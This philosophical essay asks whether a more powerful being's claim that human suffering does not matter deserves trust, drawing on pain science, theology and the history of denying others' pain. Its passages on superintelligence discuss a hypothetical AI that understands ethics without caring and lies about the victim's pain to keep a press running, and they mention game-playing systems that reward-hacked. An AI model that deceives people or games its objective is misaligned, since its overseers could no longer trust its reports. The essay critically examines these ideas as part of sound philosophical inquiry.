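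Patients who take morphine once a pain has started often say that the pain is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it. Dennett uses these patients to show a conflict between two common beliefs, that anyone who believes they are in pain is in pain and that pain is always awful. The patients seem to believe they are in severe pain, and he finds no evidence that morphine makes them forget what the word means. So either pain isn't always awful, or they are wrong to think they are in pain. Dennett concludes that our ordinary concept of pain is inconsistent and that we need a better one.

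If we decide that pain has to be awful, an outsider could tell the morphine patients that they are no longer in pain. But the outsider would be relying on the patients' own word that they don't mind, and the person in the press has not said that.

Dennett also imagines someone whose brain has all the normal causes and effects of pain but lacks some extra ingredient that makes pain real. This person believes he is in pain, gives in to torture and is grateful for aspirin. Dennett says he wouldn't want to have to tell the man how lucky he was not to have real pain. A dualist can reply that the man might feel nothing, in which case he would be lucky and his belief would be false. But if the person in the press feels agony, as Kripke's argument supposes, they aren't like this man, whatever the judge's instruments show.

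### What people with asymbolia say and do

Pain asymbolia, in which people report pain but don't try to escape it, separates pain from distress even more sharply than morphine does. In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, the philosopher Nikola Grahek emphasised that these patients can usually still say where a pinprick is and how strong it is, and tell sharp from dull. Some of them smile or laugh during the tests.

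Like Bain, Grahek concluded that asymbolia leaves the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. He also discussed a man who seemed to have the reverse condition after a stroke. When researchers applied a painfully hot laser to the man's left hand, he reported a clearly unpleasant feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and he wanted to avoid it. He couldn't describe it further, and he rejected every word on a list that included "hot", "burning" and "pain-like".

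The philosopher Colin Klein thinks that Grahek misunderstood asymbolia. In *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015), he points out that the patients often ignore other dangers too, such as threatening gestures. He thinks they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. On this view, their pains may be just like anyone else's, but the patients relate to them differently. With so few patients to study, it is hard to say who is right.

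Grahek and Klein agree, however, that these patients don't mind their pain, so doctors have no distress to relieve. The stroke patient did mind what he felt, although he wouldn't call it pain, so there was good reason to turn the laser off.

So if minding is what matters, the judge can dismiss the person in the press only by showing that the person doesn't mind what is happening. Showing that the word "pain" doesn't fit the case isn't enough. An outsider can find good evidence of whether someone minds by seeing how hard they try to escape, whether they can think about anything else, and what they would give up to make it stop. In the factory, all of this evidence indicates that the person does mind.

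### A judge that has never been hurt

A superior being that has never felt pain may not know what it is judging. In 1982, Frank Jackson described a scientist called Mary who has lived all her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If so, the physical facts weren't all the facts. Jackson concluded that materialism was false, though he later changed his mind.

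The judge could be in Mary's position with regard to pain. If Jackson's original argument is sound, the judge knows everything about the crushed hand except what it feels like, which is what the person is screaming about. Geoffrey Lee's unfeeling scientists, who were supposed to understand consciousness better than we do, would lack the same knowledge.

Materialists have answered Jackson in several ways, with different consequences for the judge. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought that Mary gains no information, only the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red. On this view, the judge isn't missing any facts about agony, but its inability to imagine agony may make it bad at judging how much agony matters.

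Other materialists say that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. Someone might know that Cicero was an orator and later learn that Tully was, without realising that these are two names for the same man. On this view, the judge would know about the person's agony under a physical description, but might not see from it why anyone would mind the agony. In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), the philosopher Joseph Levine takes up Kripke's observation that it always seems possible for pain not to have been the firing of C-fibres. Levine thinks this reveals a gap in our explanations but doesn't prove that materialism is false. A judge with a complete physical description might face the same gap.

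Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. He argued that if she really knew all the physical facts, she would know what effect each colour would have on her. If her captors tried to trick her by showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object, she would notice at once. If Dennett is right, a judge that knows every physical fact can work out what agony is like, so we can't reject its verdict just because it has never been hurt. But the judge couldn't claim ignorance either, because it would know how bad the agony was for the person in the press.

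The judge could do what the doctor did with curare. It could temporarily give itself human nerves and put its hand in the press. Afterwards it might tell the other judges that humans are right about pain. If they answered that a sincere report of agony proves nothing, they would be overruling one of their own kind on the same grounds on which it had overruled us.

### The odds of being the only ones who feel

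Even without trying this, the judge might have a reason to presume that we feel something. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that humans should presume this about intelligent aliens. They call a being behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, and they define these as patterns of behaviour, so that the definition doesn't assume that the being feels anything. The argument then goes roughly like this:

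- Behaviourally sophisticated beings have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe.
- Unless we have evidence to the contrary, we should assume that our own position in the universe isn't special, as Copernicus's successors learned to do in astronomy.
- If only humans and a few others out of all these beings were conscious, we would be special, and implausibly lucky.
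- So we should assume that we aren't among a conscious few.
- If some of these beings are conscious and others aren't, an important difference probably separates them.
- So we should presume that any behaviourally sophisticated alien is conscious unless we find such a difference.

A thousand is a cautious figure, about one for every billion galaxies. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel cite a survey in which the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. The argument needs the step about an important difference because luck alone proves less than it seems to. If a tenth of these beings were conscious, we wouldn't have to be very lucky to be among them, just as a poker player dealt two pairs has no reason to suspect cheating.

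The presumption no longer holds if an alien has a striking deficit, such as an inability to learn flexibly, or turns out to be solid wood inside. It also doesn't hold for mimics. The viceroy butterfly looks like the toxic monarch because this deters predators, so its colouring is poor evidence that it is toxic too. Similarly, a toy that says "hello" isn't greeting anyone. Schwitzgebel and Pober think much the same is true of today's language models, because their designers trained them to match human text for human readers. These models might be conscious, but their fluent conversation isn't enough to show it.

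Schwitzgebel and Pober mainly ask what humans should think about aliens. Asking what the judge should think about us extends their argument, though they do say that an alien observer should see humans as "just one of the bunch". The judge knows that its own kind is conscious. If it supposed that humans felt nothing, even though we build spacecraft and use language to call for help, it would be assuming that its kind was specially lucky to be conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober tell us not to assume such luck for ourselves. They also say that we shouldn't assume our consciousness is an especially good kind. By the same reasoning, the judge shouldn't assume that its inner life is the only sort that counts.

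A superior being also should not dismiss us because of what we are made of. Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that life could use different amino acids from ours, or silicon in sulphuric acid, and that consciousness probably arises in many different materials. They accept that consciousness like ours might need biology like ours, which suggests that a judge with a very different body should be careful about using its own experience to work out how a crushed hand feels to a human.

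The extended argument could fail if, for example, the judge did not consider us behaviourally sophisticated. A judge as far above us as we are above mice might be no more impressed by our spacecraft than we are by a mouse's nest. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that their argument also works for simpler creatures, so that if some animals on Earth are conscious, we should presume that similarly complex animals elsewhere are too. By the same reasoning, a judge whose home planet had conscious creatures about as complex as humans should presume that we are conscious. But a judge that thought nothing below its own level was conscious, even at home, would not have this reason to presume that we are.

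The judge could also set aside the presumption that we are conscious if it had a well-supported theory of consciousness that excluded us. Similarly, humans and coal both contain carbon, but nobody presumes that coal is conscious, because we already know that we differ from it. Schwitzgebel and Pober would require evidence that an unbiased outsider could recognise, so the judge couldn't just say that the difference was obvious to its own kind.

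A more basic objection is that only a conscious being can wonder why it is lucky enough to be conscious. If judges were the only conscious beings in the universe, any being surprised at its luck would be a judge, so perhaps it shouldn't be surprised. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that the comparison should include every being that behaves like an observer, conscious or not. Philosophers disagree about which beings such comparisons should include, so the judge could reasonably resist the argument on this point.

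Finally, the argument supports the claim that we are conscious, but not that we feel agony. The judge might presume we were conscious but wonder whether we were like Chalmers's Vulcan, for whom nothing feels good or bad. It would then have to look at how we behave when something injures us. Our screams could mislead it if someone had designed us to imitate judges who suffer, but we evolved without judges to copy, and we scream in factories where no judge is listening.

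## Whether intelligence, power or goodness gives a judge authority

Suppose the judge accepts that the person in the press is in agony but still says the agony doesn't matter. We ask why we should take its word for this. It answers that it is far more intelligent than we are, that nothing on Earth could resist it, and that it is good. Philosophers have long argued about whether to trust a being with these qualities, and for most of history they had God in mind.

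### Would a more intelligent being be more moral?

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung considers two arguments that a superintelligence, a mind vastly more intelligent than ours, could not have bad goals. He is writing about artificial minds, but both arguments would apply equally to a visitor from space.

One argument is that moral reasoning is part of intelligence. In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis, which suggests that their intelligence helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. The philosophers Müller and Cannon point out that humans can ask whether their own goals are sensible, so a being that reasoned better than us about everything should be able to do so too. The philosopher Peter Railton cites evidence, some of it about psychopaths,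 that people learn to notice what matters morally as part of learning to notice what matters in general. If these abilities are hard to separate, a highly intelligent being would probably have both.

Dung replies by defending the orthogonality thesis, which is Bostrom's (2012) claim in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible mind at almost every point. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something a being wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people usually want for what it buys. One of his examples is a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions,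 because a very stupid mind might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

If Bostrom is right, a superintelligence could write the best papers on ethics and be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, without wanting to do it. Being able to reconsider its goals wouldn't necessarily lead it to change them. Dung gives the example of someone who wants their football team to win. If they came to want the other side to win, their team would be less likely to win, so their present goal gives them a reason to keep it. In the same way, a mind that wanted only to make paperclips would see that it would make fewer if it started to care about people.

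Humans do change their goals, but Dung replies that we may never change our most basic ones, such as getting food and air, and that artificial minds may differ from us anyway. Engineers can train a system to pursue almost any reward. Some systems that learned to play video games found ways to score points without playing properly, such as going in circles endlessly. Dung admits that nobody knows whether engineers could choose the reward as freely for a mind that could solve many kinds of real problems.

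Bostrom's defence works best for a mind with one clear goal. He suggests that people often let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what those goals are, and he allows that a being might have the goal of becoming more compassionate. An evolved judge with a muddle of goals like ours might well reason its way to caring about the person in the press, but if the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't count on this.

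### Knowing what is right without caring

The other argument Dung considers comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström. If moral realism is true and we can discover moral truths, a superintelligence would presumably know them. Moral internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. If that is also true, it seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

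These premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. But Dung notes that realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, so fewer philosophers hold both views than these figures might suggest. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

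Dung thinks the argument fails even if we accept the stronger claim. He discusses amoralists, who know a great deal about ethics and may give excellent advice, but feel no inclination to follow it themselves. Internalists accept that a professor of moral philosophy could be like this, but they think the professor's statement "I ought to keep my promise" doesn't express a real moral judgement, perhaps because the professor means only that other people would call it a duty. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong while it turned everyone into paperclips. Internalists would insist that it wasn't expressing a real moral judgement either, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

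A very intelligent judge could therefore mislead us in two ways. It might not know that our pain matters, since a being could, Bostrom thinks, be superb at planning but lack a faculty it needs to understand moral facts. Or it might know and not care, in which case it might not care about telling us the truth either. If it wanted the factory to keep running, it might tell us the crushed hand was unimportant so that we wouldn't switch off the press. Agar would trust the judge as he trusts mathematicians, provided it is sincere, but intelligence doesn't guarantee sincerity.

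If internalists are right, we could partly test whether the judge means what it says by watching what it does about the things it calls important. If it never made any effort for them, it might be using moral words as the amoral professor does, and might not have given us a moral verdict. We would learn little from watching it ignore the press, since anyone who thought the pain unimportant would do the same.

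Most people seem to expect intelligence and goodness to go together. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with nearly 4,000 participants. In one, 362 people in the UK read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. They rated that character before and after reading that a breakthrough had hugely increased its intelligence. The researchers told them that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were.

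The participants thought that both Tom and OmegaAI would become much better at understanding moral norms, predicting harm and explaining why an action was wrong, with ratings rising by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale. They also expected both to care more about fairness, helping others and avoiding harm, but these ratings rose less, by about 0.8 points for Tom and about twice that for OmegaAI. In another study, 365 people said directly how they thought the breakthrough would change Tom or OmegaAI. On average, they expected the one they were asked about to become more morally motivated and trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

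The participants may have been right that more intelligent beings are usually kinder. Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems have tended to agree more closely with human moral judgements, although they attribute this largely to deliberate training by developers. But the studies suggest that many of us would assume a highly intelligent alien had good intentions before it had done anything to show them.

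### God's answer to Job

The judge's power would also impress us. In the Book of Job, part of the Hebrew Bible, God allows an adversary called the Satan to test a blameless man. Job loses his animals, servants and ten children, and then develops painful sores from head to foot. Three friends tell him he must have done something to deserve it. Job denies this and demands an explanation from God.

God answers Job out of a whirlwind, mostly with questions. He asks where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth, whether Job knows when the mountain goats give birth, and whether he can catch the sea monster Leviathan with a hook. Job replies that he has spoken of things he did not understand, and he withdraws his complaint.

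Some of God's questions to Job are about strength. Job can't catch Leviathan, but someone who could might still be wrong about whether Job's sores matter. The questions about the earth and the goats are better because they concern knowledge. If Job knows so little about how the world works, he may also be unable to tell why he is suffering.

This gives Job a reason to be less confident that his suffering is unjustified, but no reason to think that it is unimportant. God never says that it is unimportant. Afterwards God tells one of Job's friends that they, unlike Job, have not spoken the truth about God. God would not need to make up for Job's losses if they didn't matter, but he gives Job twice as many animals as before, and Job has ten more children.

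Readers also know why Job suffered, which Job never learns. The Satan had claimed that Job was good only because God had made him rich, and God let the Satan ruin him to test this claim. After the first disasters, God complains that the Satan provoked him to destroy Job for no reason. Job may have been right to admit that God knew more than he did, but readers can still think that God had a bad reason for letting him suffer.

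### Could the judge's verdict make itself true?

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer who worked for the family. The labourer had killed one of their slaves while drunk, so the father tied him up, threw him into a ditch and sent a messenger to Athens to ask what to do. The labourer died of hunger and cold before the messenger came back. Euthyphro's relatives tell him not to trouble himself about a murderer, but he is sure that the gods are on his side. When Socrates asks him what piety is, he eventually answers that it is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether they love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

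Philosophers now usually ask whether a single God wills things because they are good, or whether they are good because he wills them. If he wills them because they are good, they would have been good even if he had not willed them, and his will is at most excellent evidence that they are. If they are good only because he wills them, cruelty would be good if he willed it. Praising him for always willing what is good would also be empty, since he would deserve the same praise whatever he willed.

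The superior judge has a similar problem. It claims to have studied us and discovered that our suffering has no moral importance. If its verdict makes our suffering unimportant, it didn't discover anything, and it could just as well have announced the opposite without studying us. If our suffering was already unimportant, the verdict is only evidence of this, and we can ask how good the evidence is.

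Euthyphro believes the old stories in which the gods quarrel. Socrates argues that they can't be quarrelling about sizes or weights, because they could settle that by measuring, so they must be quarrelling about what is just, honourable and good. If two superior judges disagreed about whether our pain mattered, they couldn't settle it by measuring either, and we couldn't find out who was right by obeying both.

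Some believers say that goodness depends on God's own unchanging nature, so he neither follows a standard outside himself nor invents one. The Oxford philosopher Henry Mansel took a similar view in *The Philosophy of the Conditioned* (1866). He wrote that humans have a rule of right and wrong that makes them answerable to a superior, whereas God's rule comes from his own nature and implies no higher authority. But we can ask Socrates's question again about God's nature, and wonder whether cruelty would have been good if that nature had been cruel.

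### Good in another sense

Mansel caused a scandal in 1858 with his lectures on the limits of religious thought. Ryan (1979), in *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy*, explains that Mansel wanted to limit the claims of reason to make room for faith. He held that we must believe that God is good, but that God's goodness is at best analogous to ours. When we call a ruler merciful, we are thinking of what mercy does for a person or a society. In Mansel's view, God is merciful in whatever way fits the righteous government of the whole universe, and we don't know what that involves. Mansel thought we were even more likely to misjudge God than children are to misjudge adults.

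John Stuart Mill attacked this view in 1865. As Mansel quotes him, Mill wrote that if he were convinced that the ruler of the world acted on principles the highest human morality did not approve, he would bear his fate as he could. But he would not call such a being good, because he would use the word only for those who are good in the sense that people are. If the being could send him to hell for refusing, he said, "to hell I will go."

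Mill also noticed that preachers tell us God's goodness may differ from what we call goodness, but never say the same about his power or warn us that he may not be able to burn us. Mill suspected that they needed a God who could frighten people, and also had to defend doctrines that no human standard of goodness would allow. Mansel answered that philosophers had raised the same difficulties about God's power, for example by asking whether he could change the past. That is a fair answer about philosophers, but it doesn't explain why churchgoers had heard so much less about these difficulties.

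Mansel's best reply is that "good" already applies to people with different duties. A good father doesn't do the same things as a good son, but we use the word in related senses for both. Mansel imagines a father who tells his inexperienced son that some of the father's actions may not seem wise or good now, but that the son may later discover they were. The son would be foolish to answer that he won't believe his father is good in anything unless he can plainly see the goodness.

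The son would be foolish, but Mill did not make the same mistake. Mill could agree that a good being does things whose goodness we can't see, as long as the being is good in the ordinary sense. The son trusts his father because the father has fed him, comforted him and kept his promises, which are signs of goodness that the son understands. If the father had called himself good in a sense that didn't involve caring what happened to his son, the son would have no reason to trust him.

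Mansel adds that the goodness of any being depends on its nature and its job. That is true in one sense of "good", the sense in which a good thumbscrew is one that hurts. A judge might be an excellent member of its own kind in this sense, but that would give us no reason to believe what it said about pain.

Mill and Mansel disagreed less than it seemed. Mill argued that if divine goodness shares what makes human goodness good, we can reason from one to the other, and if it doesn't, nobody should call it goodness. Mansel replied that he had never forbidden such reasoning and had only warned that it could go wrong, as someone might warn that making gunpowder is dangerous without wanting to ban it. If that is all he meant, our belief that a good being would care about a crushed hand still has some weight, even against God.

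The superior judge therefore has to tell us what it means by calling itself good. If it means what we mean, it should care about the person in the press, and we need an explanation of why it doesn't. Otherwise, calling itself good gives us no reason to trust it. Mill's refusal doesn't prove that the judge is wrong, however, because someone who isn't good can still say something true.

### Reasons that we can't see

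The judge might be good in the ordinary sense and have a reason we can't understand for leaving the press alone. Many religious philosophers say this about God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* describes a debate about the philosopher William Rowe's example of a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. Rowe thought that God would allow this only if it were necessary for some greater good, or to prevent something at least as bad. However hard we think, we find no such reason. Rowe concluded that there probably isn't one, and that God therefore probably doesn't exist.

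Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that even if God had a reason, we wouldn't expect to see it. Philosophers call this reply sceptical theism, because those who give it are sceptical about our ability to work out God's plans. Wykstra later called Rowe's step from "we don't see a reason" to "there is no reason" a noseeum inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see. If a doctor drops a needle on the floor and sees no germs on it, that is no reason to think it's clean, because it would look the same if it were covered in them. Wykstra compares us to babies, who can't understand their parents' plans for them.

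Michael Bergmann makes a similar point about samples. A gardener who has grown only habaneros shouldn't draw conclusions about when all hot peppers flower. Bergmann thinks we have no good reason to believe that the goods and evils we know of, or the connections we know of between them, are representative of all those that exist. So even if none of the goods we know of justifies the fawn's death, we can't conclude that no good could.

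The less likely we would be to notice a reason, the more this weakens Rowe's evidence. Suppose we are 50% sure that there is a reason for some piece of suffering, then look for one and find none. If we had a 90% chance of noticing a reason that existed, our confidence should fall to about 9%. If we had only a 10% chance, it should fall to about 47%. Wykstra came to think that the evidence counted for something. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, he later called his claim that evil is no evidence against God "reckless", whereas Bergmann seems to give this evidence no weight.

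The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who think that sceptical theism would ruin our everyday moral judgements. Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy made this objection in 2003. Suppose a sceptical theist sees someone with a hand in a press. The theist thinks that God has a good reason for every evil he permits, and that we shouldn't expect to see what it is. So perhaps the theist shouldn't intervene, in case that prevents a greater good. But it would obviously be wrong not to intervene, so something must be wrong with the theist's views.

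Bergmann and Michael Rea replied in 2005 that believers can rely on God's command to help people. This reply is weak if we can't tell what God would have reason to command. Other sceptical theists point out that God's purposes may require only that he doesn't step in himself. A parent might not force a child to do their homework, so that the child has the chance to become responsible. The child may then get a low mark, but the low mark does nobody any good, and it would be better if the child did the homework. Similarly, God might hold back so that people had the chance to rescue one another, and a rescue wouldn't spoil his plan.

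Daniel Howard-Snyder defends sceptical theism with a dilemma. If what we ought to do depends on all the consequences of our actions, then nobody knows what they ought to do, whether or not God exists, because nobody can foresee all the consequences. If it depends on facts we can usually find out, such as the fact that someone is trapped and screaming, then we can still know we should help.

The objection also assumes that the believer can tell in advance what God will permit. If someone lifts the press after one minute, God has permitted both one minute of agony and the rescue. A believer deciding whether to help doesn't know whether God has a reason to permit a second minute. But this answer is less useful when the superior judge is standing next to the press and says it has a good reason to leave the press alone. We would then know which outcome it preferred, and a judge that was both wise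 and good might give us some reason to hesitate.

The more we suppose that the judge has good reasons we can't understand, the less we can rely on what it tells us. Critics say that if God could have a hidden reason to let a fawn burn, he could also have a hidden reason to deceive us, for example about the age of the Earth. Sceptical theists can answer that we have other ways to find out the Earth's age. They find it harder to answer when God's word is the only evidence, as many believers think it is for life after death. Similarly, we have only the judge's word that our agony doesn't matter. A good judge might tell us so even if it were false, perhaps because it thought believing it would make us happier.

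Sceptical theists also disagree with the judge about the pain itself. Wykstra and Bergmann agree that the fawn's agony is bad and that God would need a reason to permit it, which is why they argue that there may be one we can't see. Some other theologians have denied that animals suffer at all. Bergmann doubts that we can judge the overall value of an event with all its consequences, but he doesn't doubt that we can recognise some things as bad in themselves. Similarly, a beginner watching a chess grandmaster give up a queen may not see why, but is right to think that losing a queen is normally bad.

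Other philosophers go further and deny that God has any obligations to us. On their view, God would not need a greater good to justify leaving the fawn to burn. This is close to the judge's claim that the accident gives it no reason to act, but these philosophers can still accept that the fawn's pain is bad.

Rowe objected that a loving parent who let a child have a painful operation, for reasons the child couldn't understand, would stay and comfort the child. Sceptical theists reply that God may have hidden reasons for his silence too. But the parent's behaviour shows how someone can think pain is justified and still think it matters. The parent would ask for an anaesthetic, and would cancel the operation if a pill would work as well. We could ask the judge whether it would lift the press if its hidden reason disappeared. If it said no, it could no longer claim that this reason had kept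 it from helping.

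## What past verdicts on weaker creatures' pain show

Nobody has met a superior being, but humans have often judged the pain of those with less power. Powerful or learned people have ruled that animals, newborn babies and enslaved people felt little or no pain, and gave reasons that seemed good at the time. If such rulings usually underestimated pain, we have some reason to distrust a superior being's ruling that our suffering does not matter.

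### Descartes and the whimpering dog

Cottingham (1978), in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, finds no evidence that the French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650) believed that animals feel nothing, though many books report that he did. Cottingham calls this view the "monstrous thesis". Descartes did say that animals are machines that can't think or talk and that lack self-consciousness. But he also thought the human body was a machine, and in his day "automaton" probably just meant a thing that moves itself. In a 1646 letter, he wrote that if you give a magpie a treat whenever it says good-day to its mistress, the word will come to express its hope of eating. In 1649, he told the English philosopher Henry More that he denied thought to animals but not sensation, insofar as sensation depends on a bodily organ.

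Descartes divided the world into mind and matter and gave animals no minds, so a dog's hunger could only be muscles contracting and limbs jerking. Cottingham admits that a consistent follower of Descartes would accept the "monstrous thesis" that animals feel nothing, but he thinks Descartes himself was muddled about the difference between being conscious and being aware that one is conscious. Other scholars still think Descartes denied feeling to animals. The Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley, quoted in Peter Harrison's *Descartes on Animals* (1992), thought so too, but pointed out that animals might be both automata and conscious.

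*Descartes’s Conception of Beast-Machine* distinguishes Descartes's own view from that of his followers. The most famous of them, Nicolas Malebranche, wrote that animals cry without pain. One of his reasons was that a just God would not let the innocent suffer, and animals have never sinned.

C. S. Lewis offered a milder version in *The Problem of Pain* (1940). He suggested that many animals have one sensation after another but no self that connects them, so the animal has pain but nobody is there to think "I am in pain". He presented this as speculation and allowed that some cleverer animals might be exceptions. The philosopher Michael Murray set out several such theories in *Nature Red in Tooth and Claw* (2008) and argued that, for all we know, one of them might be true. The lack of a self wouldn't make the pain harmless, however, if Nagel is right that one can grasp how bad a pain is without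 noticing whose it is.

These writers started from a theory about minds or about God and worked out from it what an injured dog's whimpering could mean. None of them examined the dog and found that the pain was missing. Scientific opinion has since moved far from Malebranche's view. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), written by a group of scientists and philosophers, says there is strong scientific support for attributing conscious experience to other mammals and to birds.

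### Surgery on newborn babies

Doctors have made similar judgments about human babies. IFLScience's *In 1985 a newborn underwent heart surgery without pain relief* describes a case in which the doctors did not think babies could feel pain. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a 1980s report of similar treatment during an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. In that report, 77% of the newborns got a muscle relaxant alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic.

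Historians explain the doubt about children's pain in several ways. A 2013 review that IFLScience quotes partly blames Darwin, who grouped children with animals, "savages" and the insane as creatures whose emotional expressions were only reflexes strengthened by habit. In *Infant Pain Denial*, Fernández-Fontecha (2025) traces the doubt from 1890 to 1950 through the child study movement, behavioural psychology and paediatrics. She argues that ideas about children's pain came out of these disciplines competing for recognition.

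The doctors K. J. S. Anand and P. R. Hickey published a review of the evidence in 1987. In a reprint, Anand and Hickey (1988), in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, list the usual reasons for thinking that newborns can't feel pain, along with evidence against them:

- Early researchers thought that newborns reacted to pinpricks without using the cortex, the brain's outer layer. But the cortex has its full number of nerve cells by 20 weeks of pregnancy, and the pathways that bring it signals from the body connect to it between 20 and 24 weeks.
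- Newborns' nerves lack much of their myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals. But adult pain signals also travel along fibres with little or no myelin, and a baby's slower signals have less far to go.
- Newborns may not remember pain. But after circumcision without anaesthetic, 90% of babies in one trial behaved differently for more than 22 hours, compared with 16% of uncircumcised babies.
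- A high pain threshold would protect babies during birth. But studies of how babies cry during painful procedures suggest that newborns are more sensitive than older infants.

Even if babies remembered nothing, that would be a weak reason to dismiss their pain. Dennett imagined patients who felt pain during an operation but were given a drug that erased all memory of it.

Anand also ran experiments. In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), he, W. G. Sippell and A. Aynsley-Green studied 16 premature babies who needed the operation near the heart. All 16 got nitrous oxide and curare, the paralysing drug that some doctors had once mistaken for an anaesthetic. Eight also got fentanyl, a strong opioid painkiller. The other eight released significantly more adrenaline and other stress hormones. They also had circulatory and metabolic complications,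 and urine tests suggested that they were still breaking down more muscle two and three days later.

In 1992 Anand and Hickey published a trial of 45 newborns having heart surgery. Thirty got deep anaesthesia with high doses of an opioid, then more opioids for 24 hours. The other 15 got lighter anaesthesia and less painkiller afterwards. None of the 30 died after the operation, compared with four of the 15.

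The trials showed that weak anaesthesia was dangerous for babies, whether or not they felt anything. That was a very good reason to change how doctors treated them, but it didn't show that babies feel pain. Stress hormones are evidence of nociception, which can happen without any feeling. Anand and Hickey admitted that "nociception" was, strictly speaking, the right word for what they were discussing.

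It is also unclear how many doctors believed that newborns felt nothing. *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988) reports a survey answered by 60 of the 66 members of an association of anaesthetists in Britain and Ireland. Most thought that even newborns feel pain, but they were reluctant to prescribe painkillers. Anand, Sippell and colleagues (1988), in *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses*, blame worries about the side effects of anaesthetics. *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, likewise says that doctors in the 1980s cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that babies were insensitive to pain. Those risks were real, but few doctors would have thought they justified cutting open an adult who was paralysed and awake, so some doubt about whether babies suffer probably influenced them too.

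Brain scans provide more direct evidence about feeling. Goksan, Hartley and colleagues pricked the feet of ten newborns and ten adults in a scanner (*fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, 2015). Of the 20 brain regions that became active in the adults, 18 also became active in the babies. The other two were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which help adults attach emotional significance to an event and anticipate what will follow. The hardest pinprick given to the babies activated 14% of their brains, while the same force activated less than 1% of the adults' brains, perhaps partly because babies have thinner skin.

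In *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* (2020), Duff, Moultrie and colleagues looked for two patterns of brain activity that go with pain in adults. The first, which rises and falls with how much pain people report, also appeared in the 37 babies they scanned. The second, which reflects things like expectation and a sense of control, appeared only in the adults. In *Differential maturation of the brain networks* (2025), Jones, Batalle and colleagues found a similar order of development in the resting brains of 372 babies. The connections that adults use to sense pain matured first, followed by those for its emotional side. Those for evaluating pain were still immature at full term.

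Lorenzo Fabrizi, one of the researchers on that study, says in the Medical Research Foundation's *How do babies feel pain* that a newborn's pain is "something different" from an adult's, rather than an incomplete version of it. If he is right, the doctors who noticed that babies' brains were unlike their own were correct, but some of them drew the wrong conclusion. The superior judge may also be right that human pain is unlike its own.

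### People who could say that it hurt

Powerful people have discounted the pain of adults who could say they were hurting, as well as that of newborns, who couldn't. In the 1840s the American surgeon James Marion Sims operated on enslaved Black women without anaesthesia. *Students’ perceptions on race in medical education and healthcare* attributes this to his false assumption that Black people felt less pain.

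In her lecture *What Is Pain?*, the historian Joanna Bourke describes how nineteenth-century physicians ranked people by their sensitivity to pain, with workers and non-Europeans near the bottom. Often the same text that called these people insensible also called them inferior because they were too sensitive and exaggerated their pain. These charges contradict each other, so writers who made both had probably decided that these people were inferior before considering how much they felt. The charge of exaggeration survives in "morbus mediterraneus", a mocking name among German doctors for the complaints of patients from the Mediterranean (*“Morbus Mediterraneus” and its impact on medical care in Germany*).

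In the best-known modern study, published in 2016, the psychologist Kelly Hoffman and her colleagues asked 222 white American medical students and junior doctors about supposed biological differences between Black and white people. *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024) reports that 40% of the first- and second-year students believed that Black people have thicker skin. *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population* reports that half of those surveyed held false beliefs of this kind. Those who did rated Black patients' pain lower than white patients' and recommended worse treatment for Black patients. The others rated Black patients' pain higher and showed no bias in their treatment recommendations.

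This doesn't prove that the false beliefs caused the low ratings, because people who reject such beliefs may differ in other ways. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, suggest a different cause. In their experiments, both white and Black Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain. In two further experiments, they traced this to beliefs about a person's status, and the privilege or hardship that comes with it, rather than to race. If that is right, a judge with no opinions about human races could still make the same mistake, since it would see every human as very low in status.

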